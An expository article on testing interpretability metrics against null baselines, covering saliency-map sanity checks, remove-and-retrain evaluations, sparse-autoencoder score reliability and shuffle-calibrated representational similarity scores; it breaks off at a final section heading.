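# Testing interpretability metrics with shared benchmarks and automated baseline checks

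## Interpretability metrics and what it means to test one

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Its explanations include heat maps over images, lists of concepts that a language model seems to represent, and diagrams of the parts of a network that carry out a task. Nobody has the correct explanation of a large neural network to compare these with, so researchers grade them with interpretability metrics, which are numbers meant to express how good an explanation is. Researchers also use these numbers to rank techniques. However, several popular metrics give nearly the same score when the network is random, when the explanation is random, or when the data has been shuffled. A metric audit tests whether a metric's score responds to the property it is meant to measure.

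### What the metrics grade

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and the numbers each layer computes are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that interpreting a layer one unit at a time works badly because a single unit often responds strongly to several concepts that have nothing obvious in common. Most current methods look for something other than single units.

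A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, by its influence on the output. A common method computes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. The map shows which pixels are influential but not what the model's layers do with them.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable. High accuracy means that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a probe's result as a hypothesis that needs a further experiment.

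A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the vector h into a much longer list z of mostly zeros. Its decoder multiplies each dictionary direction by its entry in z and adds the results to get an approximation ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises large or numerous entries in z. Each entry of z, together with its direction, is called a latent (many papers say "feature"), and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept.

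A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. One well-known circuit completes repeated patterns. When a small language model processes A B C A B, one component copies information about each token (a word or piece of a word) into the next position, and a later component uses that information to find what followed B earlier and predict C. Researchers test a circuit by overwriting activations inside it to see whether the behaviour disappears, or outside it to see whether the behaviour survives.

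### Model, method and metric

Researchers in this field can score a model, a method that explains the model, or the metric that grades the method. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) write all three as functions. The model f takes an input x and returns a prediction ŷ. The explanation method Φ takes x, f and ŷ and returns an explanation, such as a saliency map. The metric Ψ, which they call a quality estimator, takes Φ, x, f and ŷ and returns a single number.

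A poor score at the end of this chain is hard to interpret. The model may not contain what the method looks for, the method may have missed it, or the metric may be insensitive to what the method found. In an example from Hedström and colleagues, the fault can only lie with the metrics. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, explained its predictions with several saliency methods, and graded the explanations with different metrics of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the model's predictive behaviour. The plain gradient method ranked first under one metric and last under another. Benchmarks such as SAEBench, for sparse autoencoders, and MIB, for circuits and causal variables, rank methods, so any flaws in their metrics also affect the rankings.

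### Reliability and validity

The terms for judging a metric come from psychology and the other social sciences. A measurement is reliable if the same object gets the same score when measured again, and valid if the score tracks the property of interest. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, also distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors reduce reliability and show up when the measurement is repeated, while systematic errors reduce validity and can leave the repeated scores in perfect agreement.

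To illustrate the difference, suppose a metric is meant to measure how cleanly an SAE latent matches one concept. A team scores four latents twice, using a different random seed each time. Because the team built the data, it also knows the true share of each latent's activations that fall on the concept.

| Latent | First score | Second score | True share on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
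| B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

A common measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the variance between objects divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between repeated scorings of the same object. Here the ICC is about 0.998 out of a maximum of 1, but the correlation between a latent's average score and its true share is exactly zero. Perhaps the metric in effect counts how often a latent fires, and A fires most. Repeating the scoring a hundred more times would not reveal this problem.

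Chanin (2026) makes the same point about real metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He examines reseed noise, the spread of scores from rescoring the same object with different random seeds, and discriminability, how far a metric separates different objects relative to its own noise. An arbitrary function of the latents could do well on both if it were repeatable.

Some widely used metrics are not even reliable. Researchers often grade SAE latents by automated interpretation. One language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a description, and another uses the description to predict where the latent will fire in other texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of this score by keeping the latents fixed and redrawing the random sample of example texts. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the ICC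 was −0.02 for a score that predicts activation strength token by token, and −0.01 for one that checks whether strong activations are exclusive to the described concept. The other two scores reached 0.18 and 0.35, still well below 0.5, the threshold under which the paper rates reliability as poor. Averages over all latents stayed fairly stable in most conditions, so a paper that reports only the average would hide this unreliability. For three of the four scores, the ten best latents on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best on the next, which matters to anyone who uses the ranking to choose latents for further experiments.

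Validity has more parts and is harder to check. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence for it. A valid measure covers the whole concept, not just the easy part (content validity), agrees with an outside criterion (criterion validity), correlates with related measures, and does not correlate with unrelated ones. The invented metric above does not meet the last requirement if firing frequency is unrelated to clean concepts.

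### Comparisons that expose a bad score

Hedström and colleagues argue that nobody can establish a metric's validity without knowing the true explanation, whereas repeating the measurement is enough to assess its reliability. Null baselines, which are objects built to lack the property of interest, partly get around the validity problem. Nobody knows how high a trained network should score, but it is often easy to build a null baseline and measure its score.

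The best-known null baseline is a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis at the time, they found brain regions that predicted human emotion. The paper describes an equivalent experiment on the language model BERT with randomised weights. A simple probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted their sentiment with non-trivial accuracy. That accuracy is therefore not evidence of anything the network learned in training, though a trained BERT may still have learned about sentiment. The probe may have worked correctly, since random layers still pass along information about the input words, but it would be a mistake to treat decodable information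 as a sign of what the network computes. Milder nulls test narrower questions by reinitialising a single block of the network, applying a random rotation to the activations, or using a checkpoint from partway through training.

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise the explanation. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of components of the same size, and learned directions with random ones. If the random explanation scores as well as the real one, either the metric is insensitive or the method has found nothing, but the comparison alone cannot show which. In the invented example, a random latent that fired as often as A would score about 0.9, which would give the team reason to distrust the metric even without the last column of the table.

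Shuffling serves the same purpose for data. A researcher permutes the labels of a probing dataset, or the pairing between two sets of activations. This destroys the relation being studied but keeps the sample size and the number of dimensions. If the score stays high, it comes from something the shuffle preserved, often the flexibility of the method. The real pairs may still be related, and the researcher can judge how strongly by comparing their score with the shuffled scores. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 shuffles are enough to get below 0.05.

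A simple baseline is a different sort of comparison, against a complete method that takes little effort to run and that a new method should beat. Examples are logistic regression on the raw activations and a guess from the model's inputs and outputs alone. A new method that loses to the baseline adds nothing on that task for the effort it takes, though the metric may be sound and the explanation may be true. Sharkey and colleagues consider competitive results against fair baselines, on real tasks that aren't cherry-picked, the highest standard for an interpretability tool. They wrote in 2025 that such evaluations were still relatively uncommon.

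Researchers can test a metric more directly when they have ground truth. They can compile a short program into a network's weights, so the correct circuit is known, or generate artificial activations from a dictionary of directions they chose. A metric that ranks explanations wrongly here has a real defect, at least in this setting. Success is harder to generalize to other networks, because toy networks are small and tidy. Hedström and colleagues caution that when a dataset specifies only the relevant input features, a model may reach its prediction some other way, in which case the "correct" explanation is wrong about the model.

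When the ground truth is known, one can also use the metric to score a perfect oracle, which is the correct answer itself. Chanin builds one for SAEs, using the true directions as the dictionary and an encoder that returns the true activations. A low score for the oracle means that the metric penalises correct answers or rewards something else. A high score proves little by itself, since a metric that always returned 1 would also give the oracle a perfect score. The oracle is most useful alongside a null baseline. The gap between their scores is the range in which real methods can show a difference, and on some metrics it may be small.

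### Continuous integration, and the same idea for metrics

In software development, continuous integration means merging small changes into a shared code base often and having a server automatically run a suite of tests on each one. A typical test runs a function on an input with a known answer and checks that the output matches. If any test fails, the server alerts the programmers and usually blocks the change until they fix it, which is why this kind of automatic check is called a gate.

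The analogous check for a metric would run whenever somebody proposed a new metric or changed an old one, for instance by switching the dataset or the language model that does the scoring. The server would score a fixed panel: one object under several seeds, a random network, a random explanation, shuffled data and, where possible, an oracle. It would then reject the metric if the null baselines scored too close to the real object. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check that covers the repeated scoring. It varies one factor, by default the random draw of texts, and the metric passes if its average ICC is at least 0.5 and the top-ranked latents overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. They call this a minimum condition for comparing scores across papers, not a guarantee of validity.

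The analogy to software tests is loose in places. A function that adds 2 and 3 must return 5, but no theory fixes how far above a random network a trained one should score, so people have to choose the threshold. Results also vary from run to run, and a check that uses too few seeds will sometimes reject a sound metric or accept a poor one. The checks need less compute than one might expect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that methods for already trained networks need no retraining, and that several nulls, such as a random rotation or shuffled labels, take a single pass through the network or less.

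### Where standardisation stands

A server of this kind would need an agreed set of tests, and interpretability does not have one. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues described several benchmarks with known answers, but said the field had no consensus on which networks everyone should study. Barez and colleagues still find in their survey that different methods use incompatible metrics. Researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, and circuits by how much of the behaviour they recover, although they use both SAEs and circuits to steer models. Barez and colleagues also criticise hand-picked examples, unreported failures, and claims of progress without adequate comparison with random activations, single neurons or purely behavioural methods.

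Its remedy is a framework with five dimensions:

- attribution faithfulness: whether importance scores match the effects of real interventions;
- completeness: how much of the behaviour the explanation covers;
- stability under new seeds, settings and paraphrases;
- causal validity: whether the identified parts are necessary, sufficient and specific;
- human interpretability: whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it.

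Under the protocol, researchers would choose baselines before applying a method and report results on all five dimensions, including poor ones. Barez and colleagues concede that their metrics are not uniquely correct, that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies. The protocol compares the method with baselines such as random directions and supervised probes, but none of its five steps audits the metrics themselves.

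## Randomisation tests for saliency maps

Saliency maps were the first well-known case in which popular interpretability methods gave much the same result for a random network as for a trained one. By 2018 researchers had many ways to compute these maps and often judged them by eye. A map looked right if, for example, its bright pixels traced the bird in a photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) showed that some maps looked just as right when the network's weights were random.

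Most of the methods tested modify the plain gradient. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the layers. GradCAM produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backpropagation.

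### Random weights and random labels

The model parameter randomisation test starts with a trained network and its saliency map for an image. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights with random ones, one block at a time from the output layer down, until none were left. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. A map that stays the same cannot help anyone debug the model, because a broken model would produce the same map.

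They measured similarity using the rank correlation between pixel scores, both signed and absolute, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. To check what these measures give for unrelated maps, they compared gradient maps with random noise and found an average similarity within 0.002 of zero over 50 photographs.

The tests used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, whichever layers were randomised. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, and its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

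Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of the bird remained visible through several rounds of randomisation, and the correlation between unsigned scores stayed high, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Whether these methods pass therefore depends on whether the researcher discards the signs before calculating the correlation.

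The data randomisation test trains a network in the usual way, but on images whose labels have been shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues trained such a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit in the image as relevant.

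An edge detector helps explain these failures. This fixed filter marks sharp changes in brightness without a model or training data, yet its output closely resembled several saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance for a network with one 3 × 3 convolutional filter. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are active. Across a uniform patch of sky, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random. Gradient × input fails on handwritten digits for a simpler reason. The background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape always shows.

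### Removing pixels and retraining

A map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. The deletion metric tests for this by replacing pixels in order of their supposed importance, for instance with grey, and tracking the model's output f for the predicted class. If x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the image with its i top-ranked pixels replaced, the deletion score is f(x⁽¹⁾) + f(x⁽²⁾) + … + f(x⁽ᵈ⁾), where d is the number of pixels. A lower score is better because the output fell early. The insertion metric instead starts with a blank image and adds the top-ranked pixels first.

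Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that a network never trained on images full of grey holes may fail because of the holes, not because of the missing information. Their alternative is called ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
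3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, five times over.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The better the map, the further accuracy should fall.

The first test used artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, and a ranking that put all 12 useless features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed in that order, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features (75% of the total) were gone, which is the correct result.

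The main experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). The controls were two pixel rankings that do not depend on the model, one random and one from a Sobel filter, which detects edges. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
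| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Photographs are very redundant. A network can learn ImageNet fairly well from a random tenth of the pixels, although the original network's accuracy drops to 0.5% on such images without retraining. The three basic methods all did worse than random removal in this test. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no improvement. On Food 101, removing the 90% of pixels it ranked most important left accuracy at 83.14%, almost the same as with intact images.

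Only two ensemble methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat the random baseline. Like SmoothGrad, both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not say why the two methods worked so well. Squaring the scores without the noisy copies brought the basic methods only slightly above the baseline.

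These results conflict with those of the randomisation test. The plain gradient passes that test but does worse than random removal under ROAR. Guided Backpropagation fails it, yet VarGrad applied to Guided Backpropagation gave the lowest accuracy of any method on Birdsnap, 5.20%. A map can be sensitive to the weights without ranking pixels well. ROAR also measures something slightly different from faithfulness, because the retrained network may use information that the original one ignored.

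### Flaws in the randomisation test

Researchers later used the similarity score from the randomisation test as a metric, treating a larger change in the saliency map as the sign of a better method. In 2023, Binder, Weber and colleagues audited this metric in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They had noticed that it gave poor scores to Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the network. Yet both methods clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blurred the top-ranked regions and measured how far the model's output fell.

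Part of the explanation lies in SSIM. For patches A and B at the same place in two maps, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it equals

(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the right-hand factor shrinks to almost nothing. Low similarity counts as a good result, so a map of pure noise gets close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness. Anyone who tuned a method to do well on this metric might simply make it noisier.

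The rest of the explanation is that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. The model is then f(x) = g(φ(x)), with only g randomised. If φ does not respond to a patch of lake behind a fish, no choice of g can make the output respond to it. A faithful map should therefore mark the lake as irrelevant both before and after randomisation, which will make the two maps similar.

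Large activations from the intact layers also tend to remain dominant after passing through randomised layers. Binder and colleagues consider a single unit with random weights and two equal-sized groups of inputs, one at least ten times stronger than the other. They derive a bound of about 3% on the chance that the weaker group's contribution exceeds a positive contribution from the stronger group. Networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, preserve even more of the original activations. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated strongly with the original scores.

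They accept the premise that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes. They conclude that the similarity score can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but cannot rank methods. They acknowledge that their own comparison also has weaknesses, because blurred images are unnatural and different ways of altering a region give different results.

### Two repaired versions

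Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the metric, which they call MPRT. Smooth MPRT (sMPRT) averages out the noise before making the comparison:

1. Make N noisy copies of the image. They recommend N = 50, beyond which results barely change.
2. Compute a map for each copy with the trained network and average the maps.
3. Randomise the network layer by layer, and average the maps for the same copies at each stage.
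4. Compute the SSIM between the two averages. Lower is better, as before.

They randomised from the input upwards, so that no intact lower layers fed the random ones. Gradient-based methods did worse relative to other methods once the noise was removed, as Binder and colleagues' argument implies. However, the gap between methods narrowed only modestly, with the largest difference in SSIM falling from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

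Efficient MPRT (eMPRT) drops the comparison between maps and looks at how complex each map is:

1. Compute the map e with the trained network, sort its pixel scores into 100 bins, and calculate the entropy ξ(e) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i.
2. Randomise every layer and do the same for the new map ê.
3. Report the relative rise, (ξ(ê) − ξ(e))/ξ(e).

eMPRT scores the relative rise in a map's entropy after the network is randomised, so a rise from 3.0 to 3.6 gives a score of 0.2. The test assumes that a random network's output is less informative, so a faithful map of it should look more disordered. A map drawn at random has about the same entropy before and after randomisation and should score near zero, so noise is not rewarded. The test also needs only two maps per image. However, the entropy is calculated from binned pixel values, without their positions. If randomisation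 moved every bright pixel but kept the same set of values, the score would be zero.

The repaired tests changed the ranking of methods considerably. Under eMPRT, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random maps scored lower than under the original metric, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below them.

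Hedström and colleagues also evaluated all three tests with the framework from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, which checks whether a metric's scores stay stable under slight disturbances and change under severe ones. In each of 16 combinations of data, network and set of methods, one of the repaired tests had the highest average. The margins were often smaller than the spread between runs, and the best result was 0.74 out of 1.

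### Replacement values and negative scores

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar check on the deletion metric. It scored more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50 and varied only the replacement for the deleted pixels, such as zeros, the average colour, noise or a local blur. The ranking of methods changed greatly with the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favoured their preferred method.

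Even in a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, the best pixel ranking for the deletion metric depends on how pixels are replaced. Setting pixel i to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the best order ranks pixels by wᵢxᵢ, as Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients do. Adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the pixel's value, so only the weights matter. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both return w, are then optimal. However, this noise raises the output wherever wᵢ is positive, so reversing their order gives the lowest deletion score. This correction doesn't affect their main point that the best ranking depends on the replacement.

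Insertion rankings were steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. None of the existing replacements both removed information well and kept the images natural. For each model, Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement image that brings the activations in the model's second-to-last layer to zero. This improves the trade-off but does not remove it.

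ROAR avoids some of these problems by retraining, and many researchers adopted it, but it has its own biases. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) offers a reason why respectable methods did worse than random. It reproduces that result on three smaller image datasets and traces it to negative scores.

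Suppose a patch of grey fur is evidence for "husky" but stronger evidence for "wolf". It lowers the probability of "husky", so a map for that class gives it a negative score. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first and leaves the fur in place, and the retrained network learns to recognise huskies by it. Hooker and colleagues' figures fit this account. On Birdsnap, keeping only the tenth of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest gave 62.64% accuracy, keeping only the lowest tenth gave 60.30%, and keeping a random tenth gave about 38%. Both ends of the ranking were informative, as one would expect if strongly negative pixels matter too. The account also explains why squaring the scores helped.

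Cai and colleagues propose ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores, or keeping the top pixels and removing the rest. To save time, they retrain only the network's final layer, on a tenth of the data. They measure the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and for removing the important pixels, where a larger area is better. Integrated Gradients scored between 20 and 72 on the three small datasets, while the plain gradient scored slightly below zero on two of them. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 with a ResNet-50 network but only 3.3 with a Swin transformer.

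Their case for the new procedure is partly circular. They had theoretical reasons to expect Integrated Gradients to win, and they count the procedure's agreement with that expectation as evidence for the procedure. The comparison with random removal, which they kept, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that expectation.

### Networks with a known mechanism

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid much of this argument by setting the networks' weights by hand. Their software package pairs artificial datasets with small networks, each built to produce one kind of behaviour. For example, one network computes a weighted sum, and in another, some features cancel the effect of others. Because they know how each network works, they can calculate the correct scores for most of the networks and measure a method's error directly.

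Every method did well on the weighted sum. On the cancelling features, Integrated Gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for a method that samples many combinations of features. The cancellation pushes gradients inside the network to zero, so neither feature gets credit. Gradient × input did poorly where a feature's zero value was meaningful, such as a heart rate of zero. Its error there was 11.9, while Integrated Gradients had no error.

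The package also revealed a bug in Captum, a widely used library. The DeepLIFT method should give no weight to features that cannot affect the prediction, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9 on this test. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step at the wrong point, and the error fell to zero when they corrected it.

Lee and colleagues derive the correct scores by setting features to a reference value, usually zero, so even when the mechanism is known, these scores depend on what counts as an absent feature. They also caution that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones.

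### What a pass means

A pass on the randomisation test now means that a map depends to some degree on the network's weights. It doesn't show that the map highlights the right pixels, and a larger change is not evidence of a better method, since random noise passes easily. Hedström and colleagues concluded that all the methods they examined pass in this sense, including Guided Backpropagation. A failure is more informative. If the map does not change when the researcher has randomised the whole network and kept the signs of the attribution values where they matter, it cannot explain what the network learned.

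Researchers later applied the comparison with random weights to sparse autoencoders, and it remains a routine check on new saliency methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the 2018 procedure to an image classifier designed to be interpretable and finds low similarity after randomisation. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the test cannot establish that.

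## Representational similarity scores against shuffled data

To compare two networks, a researcher gives both the same inputs, or matching ones such as photographs and their captions, and computes how similar the resulting activations are. Shuffling the data tests whether the score depends on the inputs being matched. For photographs and captions, the null baseline pairs each photograph with another photograph's caption. Some popular scores stay well above zero even then, and they are higher for larger networks. This weakens some of the evidence for a well-known hypothesis that networks represent the world more similarly as they improve.

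### Two scores and a hypothesis

Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each of d units. The number of units, d, is the layer's width. Y holds the activations of the second network, and row i of both tables belongs to the same input or matching pair. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the mean from each column, which gives X_c and Y_c, and then computes

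CKA(X, Y) = ‖X_cᵀY_c‖² / (‖X_cᵀX_c‖ × ‖Y_cᵀY_c‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one table also have a large one in the other. Because every pair of inputs counts, researchers call CKA a global score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it to answer questions such as whether two networks with the same architecture learn similar representations from different random starting weights.

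Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) is a local score. For each input i, it finds the k closest other inputs in X and the k closest in Y, and calculates the share that appear in both sets:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

If a photograph's ten nearest photographs and its caption's ten nearest captions have three items in common, that input contributes 0.3. The score depends only on which inputs are closest, not on how close they are.

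Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data, even on different media, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They compared vision and language models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia and found that better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. CKA, a global score, showed only a weak trend, but other studies reported convergence on global scores too. Some advocates of training on text alone cite the hypothesis because it suggests that the choice of medium does not matter in the end. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the hypothesis does not make clear what representations converge to. It argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge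 to it.

### Unrelated representations score above zero

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can score higher without being more similar. The first is width. CKA can be well above zero for unrelated activations, as a short calculation shows. Suppose every entry of X and Y is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian, and both tables have d columns.

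1. Each entry of X_cᵀY_c is a sum of products that average zero, but its expected square is n − 1. There are d² entries, so the numerator is about d²(n − 1).
2. In X_cᵀX_c, the d(d − 1) entries off the diagonal also have an expected square of n − 1. The d diagonal entries are sums of squares, and their expected square is (n − 1)(n + 1). The total is d(n − 1)(n + d).
3. The same holds for Y, so the denominator is also about d(n − 1)(n + d).
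4. Dividing gives CKA ≈ d/(n + d).

For small d this is roughly d/n, the order that Gröger and colleagues derive. If X and Y are unrelated, the expected neighbour-overlap score is exactly k/(n − 1), whatever the width, because each of an input's k neighbours in X has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in Y. The table shows both scores for n = 1,000 and k = 10.

| Width d | CKA of unrelated data | mKNN of unrelated data |
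|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The last row is plausible, because the widest models in the Platonic comparison have about eight times as many units as inputs. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the baseline, but the baseline still rises with width. Gröger and colleagues checked this on pairs of vision models from the same family, all with the same 1,024 images. The score that shuffled data could reach rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88.

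Width also inflates the score when the representations are related. In a second calculation, Gröger and colleagues give X and Y a common signal plus separate noise, so that the true CKA is ρ². As d grows with n fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 for any ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, the true value is 0.25, but a wide enough pair of layers will score almost 1. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so every input looks equally unrelated to all the others in both tables, which raises the CKA score. Identifiability metrics, which compare learned variables with the true ones, can also give uninformative representations a score above zero.

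### Picking the best of many layers

The second reason is that models have many layers. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models should match, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. If the models have L_A and L_B layers, this is the highest of M = L_A × L_B scores, and the highest of many chance scores tends to exceed a typical one.

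Suppose the chance that any one unrelated layer pair scores more than t above the average μ is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ measures the spread. The chance that at least one of the M pairs does so is then at most M times as large. This bound falls below 1 only when t exceeds σ√(2 log M), which leads to

expected maximum ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant (3 is large enough). The argument does not require the layer pairs to be independent. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, which makes the last term about 25% larger. This is an upper limit, and the real increase is smaller when neighbouring layers resemble each other.

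Gröger and colleagues confirmed the effect with artificial models made of pure noise. The highest CKA was greater for models with 128 layers than for those with 2. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so depth and width usually inflate the scores of the same models.

### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure that works for any similarity score with a known maximum, here 1:

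1. Compute the score s for the real pairing.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. They recommend at least 200.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the real one, and take the score at position 0.95(K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With K = 200, this is the 191st lowest.
4. Calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffled scores that equal or exceed s)/(K + 1).
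5. Report the calibrated score, max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

If X and Y are unrelated, the real score is equivalent to the score from one more random pairing, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold τ. The last step sets scores at or below τ to zero and rescales the rest so that a perfect score stays at 1. For example, a raw CKA of 0.55 becomes 0.50 if τ is 0.10, but only 0.08 if τ is 0.51.

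When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the procedure has to include the search over layers. Each shuffle applies the same new order to all layers of the second model, recomputes all M scores and keeps the highest. The threshold comes from these K maxima and the maximum from the unshuffled data. In the noise experiment, calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the inflation.

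The calculation takes little compute because shuffling does not change the similarities within either model. For CKA, 200 shuffles added 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card. The method assumes that inputs are interchangeable, so if they come in groups, the shuffle must preserve the groups.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe had already proposed a formula that removes the width effect, for CKA alone, in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). Calibrated CKA closely matched this debiased CKA in simulations.

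Shuffling cannot show that a similarity comes from training. Two untrained networks given the same photographs may well score above the shuffled baseline, because photographs that look alike can produce similar activations within each network. Gröger and colleagues fed identical Gaussian noise to pairs of unrelated random networks and found a calibrated CKA of zero, but noise lacks the groupings found in photographs. Comparing trained networks with random ones on real data would be a better test.

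### Which trends survived

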